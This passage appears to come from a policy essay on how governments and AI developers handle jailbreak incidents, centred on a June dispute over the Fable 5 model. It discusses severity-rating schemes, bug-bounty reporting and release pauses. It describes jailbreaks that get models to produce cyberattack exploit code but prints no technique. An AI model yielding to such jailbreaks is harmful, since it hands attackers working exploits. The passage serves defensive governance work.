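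Nearly everyone in the June dispute had a stake in it. Anthropic was defending its product, and the administration was already fighting a lawsuit that Anthropic had brought against the Pentagon. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. Even Moussouris, who wasn't paid, had seen the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her. The National Security Agency looked at Amazon's findings, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials felt they had "proof", but outsiders couldn't check it.

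CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for such cases. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer or also through a long conversation or an extended autonomous task. Depth is a useful addition because an attack on a real network usually takes many steps.

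The response would then match the rating, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. In June the government went almost straight to cutting off access. This dispute shows that a government assessor isn't automatically neutral, but an assessor would find it harder to single out a company if it had to publish its method and apply it to every company. The developer could still supply the tests and the unguarded model, but someone else would decide the score.

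### Reporting an exploit safely

Nobody can score an exploit until the person who found it reports it. Amazon told the White House, and Kahn found it unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had already proposed a more orderly system, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. Finders would fill in a standard report. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every developer it might affect.

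The last proposal fits the Fable case particularly well. If eight other models could produce the same exploit code, a report sent to one company addresses only a small part of the problem. Either the behaviour is acceptable in all of the models, or several companies need to fix it.

On June 30, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne through which researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. The programme gives finders a clear place to report, but because the channel is private, Anthropic remains the judge of the reports. In a separate programme, the Model Safety Bug Bounty, Anthropic requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such secrecy keeps attackers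 from learning about exploits that work, but it can also stop a finder from publicly disputing a low severity score. Anthropic could reduce that problem by having an outside assessor rescore a random sample of reports, then publishing how often the two scores differed.

### Holding back the next model

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June the company had argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. The two positions are compatible because nobody depends on an unreleased model, so its developer can spend weeks finding exploits and correcting false alarms without interrupting anyone's work.
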